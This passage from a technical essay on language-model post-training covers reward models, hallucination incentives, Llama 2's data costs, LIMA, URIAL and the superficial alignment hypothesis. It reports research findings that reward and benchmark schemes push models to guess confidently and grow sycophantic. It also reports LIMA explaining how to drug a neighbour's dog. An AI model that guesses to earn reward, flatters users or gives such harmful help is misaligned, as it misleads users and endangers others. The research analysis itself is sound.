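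| SFT, then PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then PPO, reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog and its owner. The model from the last row wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets. PPO improved on ordinary SFT with either reward model, but much of the benefit depended on whether the reward model's knowledge matched the policy's. Kang and colleagues didn't compare these models with one fine-tuned on long answers rewritten to fit Llama 2's knowledge.

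Human judges have the same weakness. Schulman acknowledged that annotators often lack the information to verify a statement, and that RLHF therefore rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". If annotators prefer a confident false answer to "I don't know", $c$ is negative, and a guess earns more reward than "I don't know" even when it is certain to be wrong. Preference tuning would then make the model guess more, much as it can make the model more sycophantic when judges reward agreement with the user.

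Even a perfectly accurate judge can encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, which is the case $c = 0$. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains. Among Gekhman and colleagues' models, for example, the one that always answered would win by 43 to 36. Developers want high benchmark scores, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

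Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the overall incentive to guess in place. The same incentive exists in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard reward for reasoning models as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning with that reward gives a model no incentive to abstain, however many of its own answers it is trained on.

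Changing the reward appears to help. *TruthRL* (2026) rewards correct answers, penalises false ones and accepts "I don't know" when the model is uncertain. It reports fewer wrong answers on several question-answering benchmarks.

Preference pairs can teach the same distinction if whoever builds them knows which questions the model should doubt. In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the pseudonymous blogger kalomaze describes a small, informal experiment on Qwen3-8B. Kalomaze trained a reward model to prefer confident answers about famous researchers and doubtful answers about invented ones. Reinforcement learning against that reward model made Qwen3-8B express doubt about the invented researchers much more often. In an early run, where the two kinds of question were unbalanced and the reward had no upper limit, it also began to deny knowing real researchers.

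## Llama 2 and the cost of human data

Developers have also defended preference training as a way to save money, because people can usually compare two answers faster than they can write a good one. Meta followed this reasoning when it built Llama 2, a family of openly released models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company stopped at 27,540 demonstrations of its own and then collected 1,418,091 comparisons. The paper calls the change cost-effective but gives no prices. On plausible assumptions about pay and time, a comparison cost perhaps a fifth as much as a demonstration, but Meta bought about fifty times as many, so the comparisons probably cost more in total. Models have since taken over most of the writing and much of the judging, often for less than a cent per label, so the price difference now matters much less.

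### From writing answers to comparing them

Meta's team began with public instruction data and had access to millions of third-party demonstrations, but found that many of these lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. They set them aside and paid vendors for several thousand better ones, in which annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer. One annotator asked for a poem to help memorise the first ten elements of the periodic table, then wrote it. The smaller set gave notably better results, consistent with LIMA, a study that used only a thousand examples. Models trained on data from different vendors also differed markedly.

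The team then compared the human answers in 180 examples with answers sampled from the SFT model. They were surprised to find that the model's answers were often competitive, and decided to put more of the annotation effort into preference comparisons. The check was small, and Touvron and colleagues report no score for it. Their decision is still reasonable, because once a model writes about as well as the annotators, training it on more answers of the same quality does little to improve it.

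For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, chose the better answer and marked how much better it was on a four-step scale. Meta preferred single pairs to long rankings because it wanted as many different prompts as possible, and a long ranking produces many pairs from one prompt. The first weekly batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth 249,356.

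Meta used the comparisons to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In the first four of five rounds, its 70B model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the team fine-tuned the model on those answers much as in SFT. Only then did Meta add PPO. A large part of Llama 2's second stage was therefore imitation of answers selected using the comparisons.

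### Why Meta's researchers changed their minds

In a passage headed "Beyond Human Supervision", Touvron and colleagues write that many of them at first preferred demonstrations, because a demonstration provides a target for every token while a comparison provides only one choice between two whole answers, and because reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. They came to prefer comparisons, as much for quality as for cost.

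Even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all of that variation, including the worst answers. People are arguably more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them, so a reward model quickly learns to give bad answers low scores. Successive versions of the Llama 2 chat model produced fewer and fewer bad answers.

Touvron and colleagues also argue that the best annotators' writing ability limits what SFT can achieve. Annotators can recognise a model's answer as better even when none of them could have written it, just as people who can't paint can criticise a painting.

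The limit described in the Llama 2 paper, if anything, overstates what SFT can achieve. As with the Reddit summaries, a model that copied its demonstrations exactly would only match the average writer. For it to match the best writer, the developer would have to discard everyone else's work, which requires someone to judge the demonstrations. Meta was already moving towards that kind of labour.

The claim about consistency is less secure. Meta's annotators agreed less often on close pairs, and in the Reddit study, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Touvron and colleagues also credit RLHF with language models' ability to write better than human annotators in some tasks. They can't establish this from their project, because they didn't spend an equal sum on further demonstrations and compare the results.

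### The price of a label

The cost of one label is the annotator's time plus the cost of checking the work:

$$C = \frac{w\,t}{60} + f\,\frac{w_c\,t_c}{60}.$$

Here $w$ is the annotator's hourly pay and $t$ is the number of minutes per label. A checker paid $w_c$ per hour checks a fraction $f$ of the labels, spending $t_c$ minutes on each.

Suppose annotators earn $30 an hour and take 20 minutes to write a demonstration or 4 minutes to compare two answers. A checker earning $45 an hour spends 4 minutes on each check and reviews every demonstration but only one comparison in five. A demonstration then costs $10 to write and $3 to check, or $13 in total. A comparison costs $2 to make and an average of $0.60 to check, or $2.60 in total.

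These are assumptions, not Meta's figures, but 4 minutes per comparison is a reasonable guess. A conversation with one answer averaged about 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, and the second answer added perhaps 175 words. Reading alone would take about 3 minutes at 250 words a minute.

The ratio of five to one is fragile. Each row of the table changes one part of the example.

| Change | Demonstration | Comparison | Ratio |
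|---|---|---|---|
| None | $13.00 | $2.60 | 5.0 |
| Three people judge each pair | $13.00 | $6.60 | 2.0 |
| Annotators correct a model's draft in 6 minutes | $6.00 | $2.60 | 2.3 |
| Short answers: 3 minutes to write, 2 to compare, 1 to check | $2.25 | $1.15 | 2.0 |
| Specialists on $100 an hour: 60 minutes to write, 30 to compare, 30 to check | $150.00 | $60.00 | 2.5 |

Comparisons remain cheaper throughout, but usually only by a factor of about two. That advantage would disappear if judging took as long as writing, for example if an annotator had to run two programs and find the bugs in both.

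Under the original assumptions, Meta's demonstrations would have cost about $360,000 in total and its comparisons about $3.7 million, even though each comparison cost less than a demonstration.

Most published prices for comparisons are below $2.60, because crowdworkers did the work and the texts were fairly short. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators earned $18 an hour, and 2,000 rankings and 4,000 individual ratings cost $1,000. That is 17 cents per label, or about 33 seconds of work at that wage. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates $0.67 for a comparison of Reddit summaries, based on Google's price per word for classification tasks and excluding the cost of training annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, reports 10 seconds to 5 minutes of work per pair, at $0.10 to $0.70. Lambert gives a higher range for human preference data, from $1 to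 more than $10.

Raghavendra and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per human-written demonstration. That is close to the $0.67 for a comparison, but at $18 an hour a dollar buys little more than 3 minutes of work, which isn't enough to write the long, careful answers that Meta wanted. Published prices are therefore better evidence that comparisons are cheap than that they are much cheaper than good demonstrations.

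### The price of an improvement

The price of a label matters only relative to how much the label improves the model. If a demonstration costs five times as much as a comparison but improves the model ten times as much, demonstrations are the better purchase.

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. It carries less if the annotator is unreliable. For someone who picks the better answer with probability $p$, and with no prior reason to expect either answer to win, the information is

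$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \ \text{bits}.$$

A comparison provides 0.71 bits of information when the annotator is right 95% of the time, 0.28 bits at 80% and 0.007 bits at 55%. At $2.60 per comparison, a bit costs about $9 when the annotator is right 80% of the time and about $360 at 55%.

A demonstration contains far more information than a comparison. If each token of a 234-token answer carries one bit of information on average, the answer holds 234 bits, and a $13 demonstration costs less than 6 cents per bit. This denser signal first attracted Meta's researchers to demonstrations. But most of those bits concern wording, while the fraction of a bit in a comparison concerns which answer people prefer. Counting bits therefore helps explain why one comparison achieves so little by itself, but not which kind of data improves a model more per dollar.

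For grade-school mathematics and instruction following, Raghavendra and colleagues considered demonstrations that cost anywhere from ten times as much as a preference pair to a fifth as much. The mixture that had worked best at equal cost, with some demonstrations and a larger share of pairs, remained the better value unless demonstrations were much cheaper than pairs.

Buying no demonstrations worked badly, particularly in mathematics. The base model often gave answers without working, and DPO alone did not teach it the required step-by-step format even with 10,000 pairs. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on SFT improved results by 15% to 20% on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. However, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone in mathematics. Models had also generated the data for both tasks, so the study provides little evidence about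 the quality of human labels.

The argument for stopping at some number of demonstrations is that returns diminish. Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier work in which gains from SFT data followed a power law, so each further gain needed a much larger increase in data. For example, if a model's error rate fell in proportion to $n^{-0.3}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, halving the error would take about ten times as many demonstrations.

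For Meta, that would have meant roughly 248,000 more demonstrations. At $13 each, they would have cost $3.2 million, not far below the $3.7 million assumed for all its comparisons. The exponent is invented, but the example shows why a team might stop at 27,540 demonstrations even if more would still help. The example doesn't account for the diminishing returns of comparisons.

The 180-example check suggests a further saving. Suppose the model writes as well as the average annotator, and its answers vary in quality. It can write three answers to a prompt at almost no cost, and an annotator can find the best with two comparisons, for $5.20. If quality follows a bell curve and the annotator judges perfectly, the best answer is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than a typical one, which a human would charge $13 to write. The developer can then use the best answer as a demonstration,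 so selection can provide better demonstrations for less money even with plain SFT.

A reward model saves more money because it can score thousands of new answers without further payment to annotators, whereas developers must pay someone to write each new demonstration.

### Why comparisons stay expensive

Meta had to keep updating its reward model because each round of training changed the answers the reward model had to score. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on answers unlike those in its training data. Before starting another round, they therefore collected new comparisons of answers from the latest models.

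Demonstrations don't go out of date in this way because, as Lambert points out, developers train a base model on them directly and don't need to match them to the model's current answers. Comparisons are closer to a recurring expense, and Meta's became worse value as the project went on. The average example grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, so each took longer to read. Annotators also rated a much larger share of pairs as nearly equal, because both answers now tended to be good.

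These close pairs were hard to learn from. The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice on helpfulness data kept out of training.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the last row is barely above chance. Touvron and colleagues tried training the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores in clearer pairs. The larger of the two gaps they tested raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but did not improve it on the closest pairs.

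They argue that the clear pairs matter most for improving the model, which is plausible, since choosing wrongly between two equally good answers does no harm. But it also means that much of the money spent on later batches bought judgements that mattered little. Choosing pairs more carefully can reduce the waste. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compared ways of choosing which answers to show annotators. Random pairing used a limited budget inefficiently. The best method tested ran a tournament in which each new pairing depended on earlier results and on how much information the next judgement was likely to add.

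Although new pairs were becoming less useful, Meta's reward models were still gaining accuracy from more data when the project ended, and larger models were more accurate than smaller ones. Touvron and colleagues expected better reward models to produce better chat models. That usually holds only while the scores reflect what people like, and even if accuracy is still rising, another batch of data may not be worth its price.

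Checking comparisons is difficult too. An editor can spot a bad demonstration by reading it, but a careless choice between two decent answers looks the same as a careful one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain that a preference has no single true answer to check against, and that the finished model's performance reveals little about any one annotator. They cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

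Suppose a careful annotator agrees with an expert on 75% of pairs, and a tired one chooses at random on a third of them. The tired annotator will still agree with the expert about 67% of the time. With 100 checks, the standard error is more than 4 points, so the expert could easily confuse the two. At the $3 per check assumed above, 100 checks cost $300 per annotator. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose testing whether annotators are consistent with themselves, which in some conditions requires inspecting fewer samples.

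According to Lambert, a smaller contract for such data costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers expect to throw away more of the early batches while they are still refining the instructions, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. They have to book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. If their training system isn't ready, they may be paying for comparisons of answers from models they have little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never contributes to a final model.

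### When models write and judge

Meta's researchers thought that human writers would limit SFT. That limit has largely disappeared for ordinary prompts, because developers now take most demonstrations from stronger models. Lambert writes that synthetic data has "largely won" for SFT, since these models write better answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. If a developer has access to a stronger model, the quality of that model now limits what imitation can achieve.

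Generated data also costs very little. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for GPT-4o to write a worked solution to a school mathematics problem and $0.0011 for it to judge a pair. At those prices, Llama 2's 27,540 demonstrations would have cost $63 and its 1.4 million comparisons about $1,600. Meta's conversations were longer, so they would have cost more, but still far less than human labels. Judging is still about half the price of writing, but the difference is only a tenth of a cent per example, so hardly anyone would choose a training method because of it.

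Because price is now a minor factor, the choice between demonstrations and comparisons depends mainly on how each affects the model. Comparisons still had an advantage in the experiments with Tülu and Olmo 3 described earlier.

Developers can also use on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes an answer and a stronger model supplies its own probabilities for each token. Like SFT, this gives the first model feedback on every token, but the feedback is on its own answers, including its mistakes. It doesn't require preference pairs. Lambert lists Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with newer forms of distillation.

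In most published comparisons, AI judges cost at most a tenth as much as human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, and Lambert now puts AI feedback at under a cent. In *HRLAIF* (2024), having three annotators label one pair cost 6.3 yuan, while having a model label all nine answers to a prompt cost at most 0.35 yuan.

It is harder to tell whether these labels are good enough. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between answers in their helpfulness tests. Its choices matched the annotators' 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for Meta's reward model. Both figures are low partly because so many of the pairs contained answers of similar quality.

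A later comparison is more favourable to model judgements. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset in which models wrote the prompts, answers and judgements. To test the judgements, they asked three doctoral students to label 300 pairs. The students agreed with one another on 77% to 80% of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with the students on 79% to 89%, so by this test GPT-4 could replace an average annotator.

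The six models in the study agreed with one another even more often, on about 90% to 96% of pairs. They may have agreed because they were accurate or because they shared the same biases, which a developer would not notice by checking the models against each other. *HRLAIF* found that basic AI labels were much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions, and improved them by having the model work through mathematics and multiple-choice questions in several stages.

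*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines the two kinds of label. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 of its pairs, while an automatic process curated tens of millions more. The human-verified pairs were a few percent of the total but, according to the project's own analysis, accounted for most of the improvement.

### What people are still paid for

Spending on human data has grown even as models have taken over routine labelling. Mercor, an American company, recruits professionals to train and evaluate models for customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, cites a report by The Information that Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch,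 reports gross annual revenue of more than $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for micro1, both competitors of Mercor.

The contractors include doctors, lawyers, writers and researchers with doctorates. They can earn up to $100 an hour, according to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Mercor was then paying more than $1.5 million a day to a pool of over 30,000 people. That averages only about $50 a day each, so most of them presumably work a few hours a week or less.

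These totals combine comparisons with other work, so they aren't evidence that developers still buy preference pairs in bulk. Much of the money pays for experts to evaluate models' answers in fields such as law, medicine and programming. Lambert adds that human effort now also goes into writing prompts, which determine what a model practises, and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. People also still create benchmarks and their reference answers. Academic studies find synthetic preference labels about as good as human ones, but Lambert reports that the leading developers treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

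Meta's cost argument still applies best to this expert work. A developer with the strongest model in a field has no better model to copy, and an AI judge may not know whether a new proof or an unusual diagnosis is right. The developer must again choose between paying a person to write an answer and paying one to assess the model's answer. But the saving depends on how long verification takes, and an expert who must check every step may need almost as long as they would to write a solution.

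Experts can get around this by writing a task and a reliable way to check the result. If a specialist paid $100 an hour spends three hours writing such a task and the model attempts it 10,000 times, the human labour costs 3 cents per attempt. Mercor has moved in this direction by agreeing to buy Deeptune, a start-up that designs simulated software environments where models practise tasks. Unlike Meta's reward models, a fixed check doesn't lose accuracy as the model's style changes, but the task stops being useful once the model succeeds at every attempt.

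## LIMA: how far a thousand demonstrations go

If a small set of excellent demonstrations were enough to make a good assistant, developers could avoid the cost of collecting comparisons. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) makes the best-known case that such a set is enough. The researchers fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples with the ordinary SFT loss and no preference tuning. Crowd workers judged the resulting model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of the test prompts. This is strong evidence that SFT alone can produce a likeable assistant. But the researchers didn't try preference tuning on the same model, so the study can't show that it would have added nothing.

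Zhou and colleagues explain the result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. A base model's training data includes forum arguments, exam papers and instruction manuals, so it could continue a question in the style of any of them. If SFT only has to select one of these styles, a small number of examples should be enough.

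The hypothesis compares pretraining with all later training, so one could accept it and still think that preference comparisons are the better way to choose the style. As the first section showed, the RLHF optimum only reweights answers the reference model can already give. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a strong penalty may just amplify existing behaviour, while SFT on good enough demonstrations can teach new behaviour.

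### Choosing the examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted the prompts to vary but the answers to share one style. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing and 50 from a collection of standard language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it. The set includes 13 answers that fully or partly refuse a harmful request.

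The LIMA researchers took high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange and kept the top answer only if it scored at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers. Stack Exchange scores come from users' votes, so users had already ranked 400 of the demonstrations above other human answers to the same question. To that extent, LIMA is SFT on chosen answers, and the researchers got the preference judgements for free before training. They also picked the final model by reading its answers to 50 development prompts, because its loss on held-out text rose while its answers improved, as with InstructGPT.

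LIMA tested which data choices mattered by training a 7B model on sets of 2,000 examples and having ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. Training on filtered Stack Exchange answers raised the score by about half a point compared with unfiltered ones. It also led to a higher score than training on wikiHow articles, which are just as polished but all answer "how to" questions, though the two sources differ in other ways too. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no difference to the score.

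The flat scores don't show that the model had stopped learning anything besides format. The grading instructions reserved the top score for answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and gave a 5 to an otherwise excellent answer with poor organisation. A grader following those instructions will mostly notice format, which a model learns quickly according to the hypothesis.

### The comparison with GPT-4

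The crowd workers compared LIMA with each of the other models on 300 prompts and could call a tie. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

Counting ties in LIMA's favour makes the contests look closer than they were. The workers strictly preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time. They strictly preferred Bard's 42% of the time, more often than they preferred LIMA's. Either gap would matter to a company that sells an assistant.

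LIMA's win over DaVinci003 doesn't show that SFT can match RLHF, because the two models had different base models and different demonstrations. The only comparison model built on LLaMA 65B was one that Zhou and colleagues trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. The workers preferred LIMA, but this result compares two SFT datasets. To test preference tuning, the researchers would have had to apply it to LIMA and compare the model before and after.

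The test prompts also resembled the training prompts. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300, and they admit that the writers had considerable contact with the people who wrote the training prompts. When they examined 50 answers closely, 44 met the request and 25 were excellent, but 43 of the 50 prompts had a training example in a related format. On 20 prompts with no such example, 16 answers met the request, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

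### Rare and harmful prompts

A few hundred prompts reveal little about rare failures. Even if a model answered all 300 well, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It could refuse an openly harmful request, such as one for a celebrity's address, but it did worse when the harmful intent was implicit. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's noisy dog, LIMA suggested a drug and explained how to give it.

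Thirteen refusals are very little safety training, so this result doesn't show that SFT can't teach a model to refuse. A few demonstrations largely fixed another of LIMA's weaknesses. The original training set contained no dialogues, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues reduced failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. But a developer has to know about a weakness before writing demonstrations for it, and people who want to misuse a public assistant may find it first.

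Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer. Meta's Llama 2 team, which cited LIMA to support using fewer demonstrations, used comparisons between answers to make weak ones rarer.

### An assistant made by prompting

If SFT only selects a style, a prompt might do the same without any training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a method called URIAL, which puts about 1,000 tokens of general instructions and three example questions with answers before each question. The example answers open warmly, list their points and end with a summary.

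GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers out of 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The Llama 2 70B base model averaged 4.74 with URIAL, while Meta's chat version, trained with SFT and RLHF, averaged 4.67. Mistral 7B also scored higher with the prompt than after its developer's SFT (4.63 against 4.44). Llama 2 7B with the prompt scored lower than its chat version (4.33 against 4.47), mainly because its answers were less safe.

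Lin and colleagues also measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had a Llama 2 chat model write answers, then gave the base model the preceding text at each token and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice. On average, the base model ranked that choice first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were often words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer. Two models trained only with SFT showed similarly small changes.

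A small number of changed tokens can still have a large effect. In a 300-token answer, 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and one of them may determine the rest of the answer. A reply to a dangerous request that opens with "Sorry" will probably continue very differently from one that opens with "Sure". Like the SFT loss, the measure doesn't distinguish important words from unimportant ones. It also gives the base model the chat model's text at every step, so the base model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

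*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The table compares base models using URIAL with the versions their developers fine-tuned.

| Model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, fine-tuned | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, fine-tuned |
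|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL did better than fine-tuning on the first reply only for Llama 2 70B and an earlier Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It did worse on the second reply for every model, partly because its prompt had no two-turn examples. Adding some raised the second-reply score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the fine-tuned version's 7.73.

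Some of URIAL's success came from the way Lin and colleagues generated text. They always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. More random sampling could hurt the base model badly, whereas the fine-tuned version did about equally well at every setting. Fine-tuning had evidently improved the less likely answers as well as the most likely one, which a test using only the most likely answer would miss. However, the fine-tuned models had been through SFT and often RLHF, so these results don't show which stage was responsible.

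### When style is enough to convince a rater

The evidence from LIMA and URIAL depends heavily on people or models judging which answer seems better. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such judgements can mislead. They trained base models with up to 13 billion parameters to copy ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

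On benchmarks, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. LLaMA 13B scored 20 on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, before imitation training and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models matched ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, compared with 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, an imitation model used the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

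These findings support the superficial alignment hypothesis, because broad fine-tuning did not add knowledge, while a larger base model helped a great deal. They also weaken LIMA's evidence for the hypothesis, since crowd workers may not notice when a confident answer is wrong. A reward model trained on those workers' choices would presumably score the same confident style highly, so the findings aren't an argument for preference tuning either.

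Narrow imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, its score rose from 20 to 27.

### Testing the hypothesis on harder tasks

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 solutions to school math problems. The LIMA-tuned model got 14.7% of the GSM8K test questions right, and the math-tuned model got 46.5%. GPT-4o then compared their answers, using the same instructions as LIMA's judges. It preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84.4% of the time and the math-tuned model's 0.24% of the time.

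In their other experiments, 100 examples were enough to remove most formatting mistakes, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew. This was the source of the power law mentioned in the section on Llama 2, in which accuracy $P$ grows with the number of examples $D$ as

$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ depends on the task and the model. If $b$ were 4, for instance, 16 times as many examples would double the accuracy. LIMA's helpfulness scores hadn't moved at all over a similar increase. This is good evidence against the idea that a thousand demonstrations teach a model all it can learn from fine-tuning. But the improvement came entirely from more SFT, so it provides no reason to add a second stage.

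*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to define "superficial" more exactly, as whatever a model can gain from changes to its final layer alone. Such changes were enough to make a model safer and less toxic, but they left a gap on school mathematics and TruthfulQA.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to single out the final layer. They ask instead how much information one must add to a model. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, they define the complexity as

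$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\},$$

the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model's weights $\theta$. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. No one can compute the true minimum, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

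The base models tested scored below 30% on GSM8K, but a program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32B Olmo 3 base model's score to 72.2%. SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score on the same test. After full post-training, adding more than about a kilobyte hardly improved the models further, though their developers had included training data for these tests.

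Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the final program, not the data and computation they used to find it. The difference between a mediocre assistant and a good one might fit into a few kilobytes and still take thousands of comparisons to discover. Their results therefore support a precise form of the hypothesis, but they don't show that demonstrations are the best way to supply the missing information.

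### When SFT alone is a reasonable choice

The budget study by Raghavendra and colleagues is more useful for this decision because it starts SFT and preference tuning from the same base models. As in the section on Reddit summaries, SFT alone was best on small budgets, and this broadly held when the researchers replaced DPO with KTO, another preference method. SFT also improved steadily with more data in Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, while DPO applied directly to the smaller base models achieved little or nothing.

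*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that DPO added only marginal gains to strong SFT in a model the size of GPT-2. One of the tasks tested was deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. Because this task has only two possible answers, a demonstration of the right one also identifies the wrong one, so a preference pair adds no information.

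SFT alone is a sensible choice for a narrow task that the base model can nearly do already, especially if each request has one correct answer or a fixed format. It also makes sense when the developer can collect only a few hundred labels, or can get plenty of good demonstrations from a stronger model. The demonstrations need to be consistently good, because no later stage will correct the bad ones. If the developer also has some rejected answers, a method like ORPO can use them in the same training run.

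Mistakes should also do little harm or be easy to catch. A clinic that wants to turn dictated notes into a standard form would probably gain little from a reward model if it has 500 carefully edited examples and pays someone to check every form. A public assistant gets many more kinds of request, some of them hostile, and nobody checks its answers before users see them. In either case, the developer should measure accuracy on the task itself, because anyone relying on GPT-4o's verdicts in the mathematics test would have chosen the model that got 85% of the questions wrong.

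## Why learning a judge first can beat fitting the answers directly

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that learning to judge answers takes less data than learning to write them, so a developer gets more out of a set of comparisons by training a judge on it first. They favour this explanation over the classical argument for letting a model practise on its own answers. That argument starts from a problem Stiennon and colleagues pointed out: SFT trains a model only to continue other people's text, but the model must continue its own when it answers a user. Researchers who train machines to imitate experts have known of this problem since the 1980s, but the argument fits language models less well than it fits robots.

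### How small mistakes compound

In 1988, a neural network called ALVINN learned to steer a van from recordings of a human driver. The driver never strayed far from the right path, so the recordings didn't show how to get back to it. Once such a network drifts, the road looks unlike anything in its training, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further. Researchers call the corresponding problem in text generation exposure bias, because training has exposed the model only to text written by people.

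Ross and Bagnell gave the standard bound in 2010. Suppose a copier makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step when it is in situations like those in its examples. If each bad step costs 1 and the task lasts $T$ steps, then

$$\text{cost(copier)} \leq \text{cost(expert)} + \epsilon\, T^2.$$

One factor of $T$ appears because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake, and the other because an early mistake can spoil every later step. A copier that always recovered immediately would add only about $\epsilon T$ to the total loss.

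For a language model, the steps are tokens. If it makes an error independently on 1% of tokens, a 200-token answer has a $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, chance of containing no errors. The average answer has 2 bad tokens if each error affects only its own token, but about 114 if the first error makes every later token bad too. For a 100-token answer, these averages are 1 and about 37, so doubling the length doubles the number of bad tokens when errors stay isolated and roughly triples it when they spread.

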